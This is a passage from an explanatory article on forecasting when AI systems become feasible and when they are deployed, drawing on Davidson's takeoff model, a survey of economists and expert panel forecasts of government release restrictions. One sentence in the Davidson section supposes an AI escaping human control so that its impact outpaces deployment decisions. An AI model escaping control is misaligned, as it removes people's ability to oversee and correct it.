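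The median hardly moved, but the range became much wider at both ends. Presumably the chance of sudden jumps lowered the fast end and the lags raised the slow end. Because he made both adjustments together, a reader who disagrees about the lags can't remove only that adjustment.

All of these figures are about what AI could do. In a post on the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson separates this "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff", which depends on use. Davidson estimates that the capabilities takeoff will take about three years. If developers succeed in making AI do what people intend, Davidson expects its deployment to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. The post attributes this delay to the usual slow spread of new technology, resistance from workers and organisations that AI would replace, and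 caution about handing decisions to machines.

The post also explains why ten years might be too long. A company with very capable AI might keep it for its own research at first, then release something far better all at once. Highly capable AI might also help persuade regulators to allow its use. And if AI escaped human control, its impact could grow faster than its capabilities had, because human decisions about deployment would no longer hold it back.

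Fast progress could change which systems organisations adopt. Redesigning work around an AI that does a fifth of the tasks normally takes years. If an AI that can do all of them will arrive in three years, many organisations will skip the redesign for the weaker system. A forecaster who estimated that system's lag from past cases would then be predicting a deployment that never happens.

Davidson's model also shows when adding a lag to a feasibility date doesn't work. Using his best guesses, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if only people do the research, and about 5 if AI helps. So if an AI company were slow to use AI in its own research, feasibility itself would be delayed. According to the post, such lags will probably be short, since AI companies face few barriers to using their own systems. A forecaster can usually add a ministry's lag at the end, but has to include any lag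 in AI research in the model of progress.

### Asking about effects with capability held fixed

Another way to separate ability from use is to tell forecasters how capable AI will be and ask them to predict only the consequences. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It gave respondents scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and told them that these were about capabilities, "not adoption". Regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work might still delay its use. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, so the scenarios are close to statements about feasibility.

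In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave it a 14% chance on average.

| Economists' median forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

The typical economist expected generative AI to assist with less than a quarter of work hours, even if AI could do most work better than people. When economists explained why powerful AI would bring only modest growth, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

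Karger and colleagues then asked where the spread in the forecasts came from. Economists might disagree because some expect faster AI progress, or because they expect different effects from the same progress. To separate these, the researchers used a standard result called the law of total variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

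They then split each part again, into each economist's own uncertainty and disagreement between economists. This required a full probability distribution from every economist. The economists had given 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles twice, once for the rapid scenario and once with no scenario assumed. The researchers fitted curves to these answers, used the curves to work out distributions for slow and moderate progress combined, and pooled the results. They dropped answers that implied impossible distributions, which made up 11–21% of the total, depending on the question.

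| Source of the variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| An economist's own uncertainty about effects, given AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about effects, given AI progress | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| An economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

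On both questions, disagreement about the effects of AI progress was far larger than disagreement about AI progress itself. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Since rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

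This contradicts a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, which held that people disagree about AI rather than economics. Both could be right about different groups. The survey included few people with the most extreme expectations of AI progress, and its most capable scenario may have been too mild for them. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents could have imagined different systems under the label "rapid", which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics.

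Combining the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, because an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress then appear to disagree only about the effects of that progress. A rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that this explains about 2 of the 16 percentage points for GDP growth, so the main result still holds.

The decomposition shows that forecasters who agree about capability can still expect very different consequences, so asking a panel when AI will be feasible and then assuming one standard lag would hide most of their disagreement. That disagreement isn't only about lags, because "effects" also covers recessions, ageing populations, new jobs and government policy. The decomposition also shows that each economist's own uncertainty matters more than the differences between economists, which is a good reason to ask for a range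 of lags instead of a single number.

### The chance that a government restricts a release

Political events are often the hardest to forecast, but panels have begun to estimate the chances of some of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. The median expert put the chance at 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

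These figures imply a fairly steady annual risk of a restriction. If no government has acted by 2028, the chance of a restriction in the next two years is 25 ÷ 75, or 33%, which is about 18% a year. If none has acted by 2030, the chance in the next four years is 25 ÷ 50, or 50%, which is about 16% a year.

Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

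A forecaster can't use the 50% directly in a deployment forecast because it covers any AI system and any of three governments, and doesn't specify how long a restriction would last. If she thinks a restriction by 2030 would have a one-in-five chance of covering the model her agency needs, and would last 18 months, her list should include a 10% chance of an 18-month delay to deployment. Her feasibility estimate should change only if the restriction also stops the developer from using or improving the model.

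The exact wording of a forecast question also affects which interruptions count. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. That ruling was correct for the question as written. But a British agency planning to use Fable 5 would still have lost access, so it should have changed its deployment forecast even though the panel's question stayed open. A planner should define an interruption by its effect on her own project, then look for the closest published forecast.

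### Recording adjustments in advance

A fair objection is that a forecaster who can choose her own interruptions can justify any date. She can blame an election if the software arrives late, or say she always thought an interruption was unlikely if it arrives early.

Changing the chance of an interruption can lower a forecast only so far. If the forecaster of the disability software raises the chance of the three-year halt from 5% to 50%, her forecast for 2034 falls only from 48% to 35%, and even if the halt is certain, it is still 21%. To go lower, she has to add more interruptions, make them longer or change the lag. Readers can see any of these changes if she wrote down her original assumptions, but otherwise she could invent an excuse afterwards.

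She should therefore publish a record before any of the interruptions can happen, and follow one rule: an interruption can explain a missed date only through the stage and by the length in that record. The record for the disability software might look like this:

| Entry | Recorded at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Event | a first agency relies on the software in ordinary work |
| Feasible by 2030 | 70% |
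| Lag | 1, 4 or 10 years (30%, 40%, 30%), with the past cases used |
| Interruption | 20% chance of a three-year halt, affecting deployment only |
| Deployed by 2034, no halt | 49% |
| Deployed by 2034, all things considered | 43% |
| Deployed by 2034 if the halt happens | 21% |

If the software still isn't feasible in 2034, the forecaster can't blame a halt to deployment, because she recorded that such a halt leaves feasibility unchanged. If the halt lasts five years, she can excuse only the three she predicted, and the other two count as an error in her estimate. She should also include an entry for interruptions she hasn't thought of, with a probability and length fixed in advance, so that she can't use a surprise to excuse a delay of any length. She can change the forecast at any time by adding a dated entry with the reason, but she must leave the old entries in place so that others can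 score them.

One outcome is little evidence of whether a 43% forecast was good. A list of interruptions is easier to check, because each item is a separate prediction. Suppose a forecaster lists ten unrelated interruptions and gives each a 10% chance. She should expect about one to happen. The chance of four or more is only about 1%, so if four happen, she has probably been too optimistic. If she makes three such lists and nothing on any of them happens, which has about a 4% chance, she has probably been padding her forecasts with delays.
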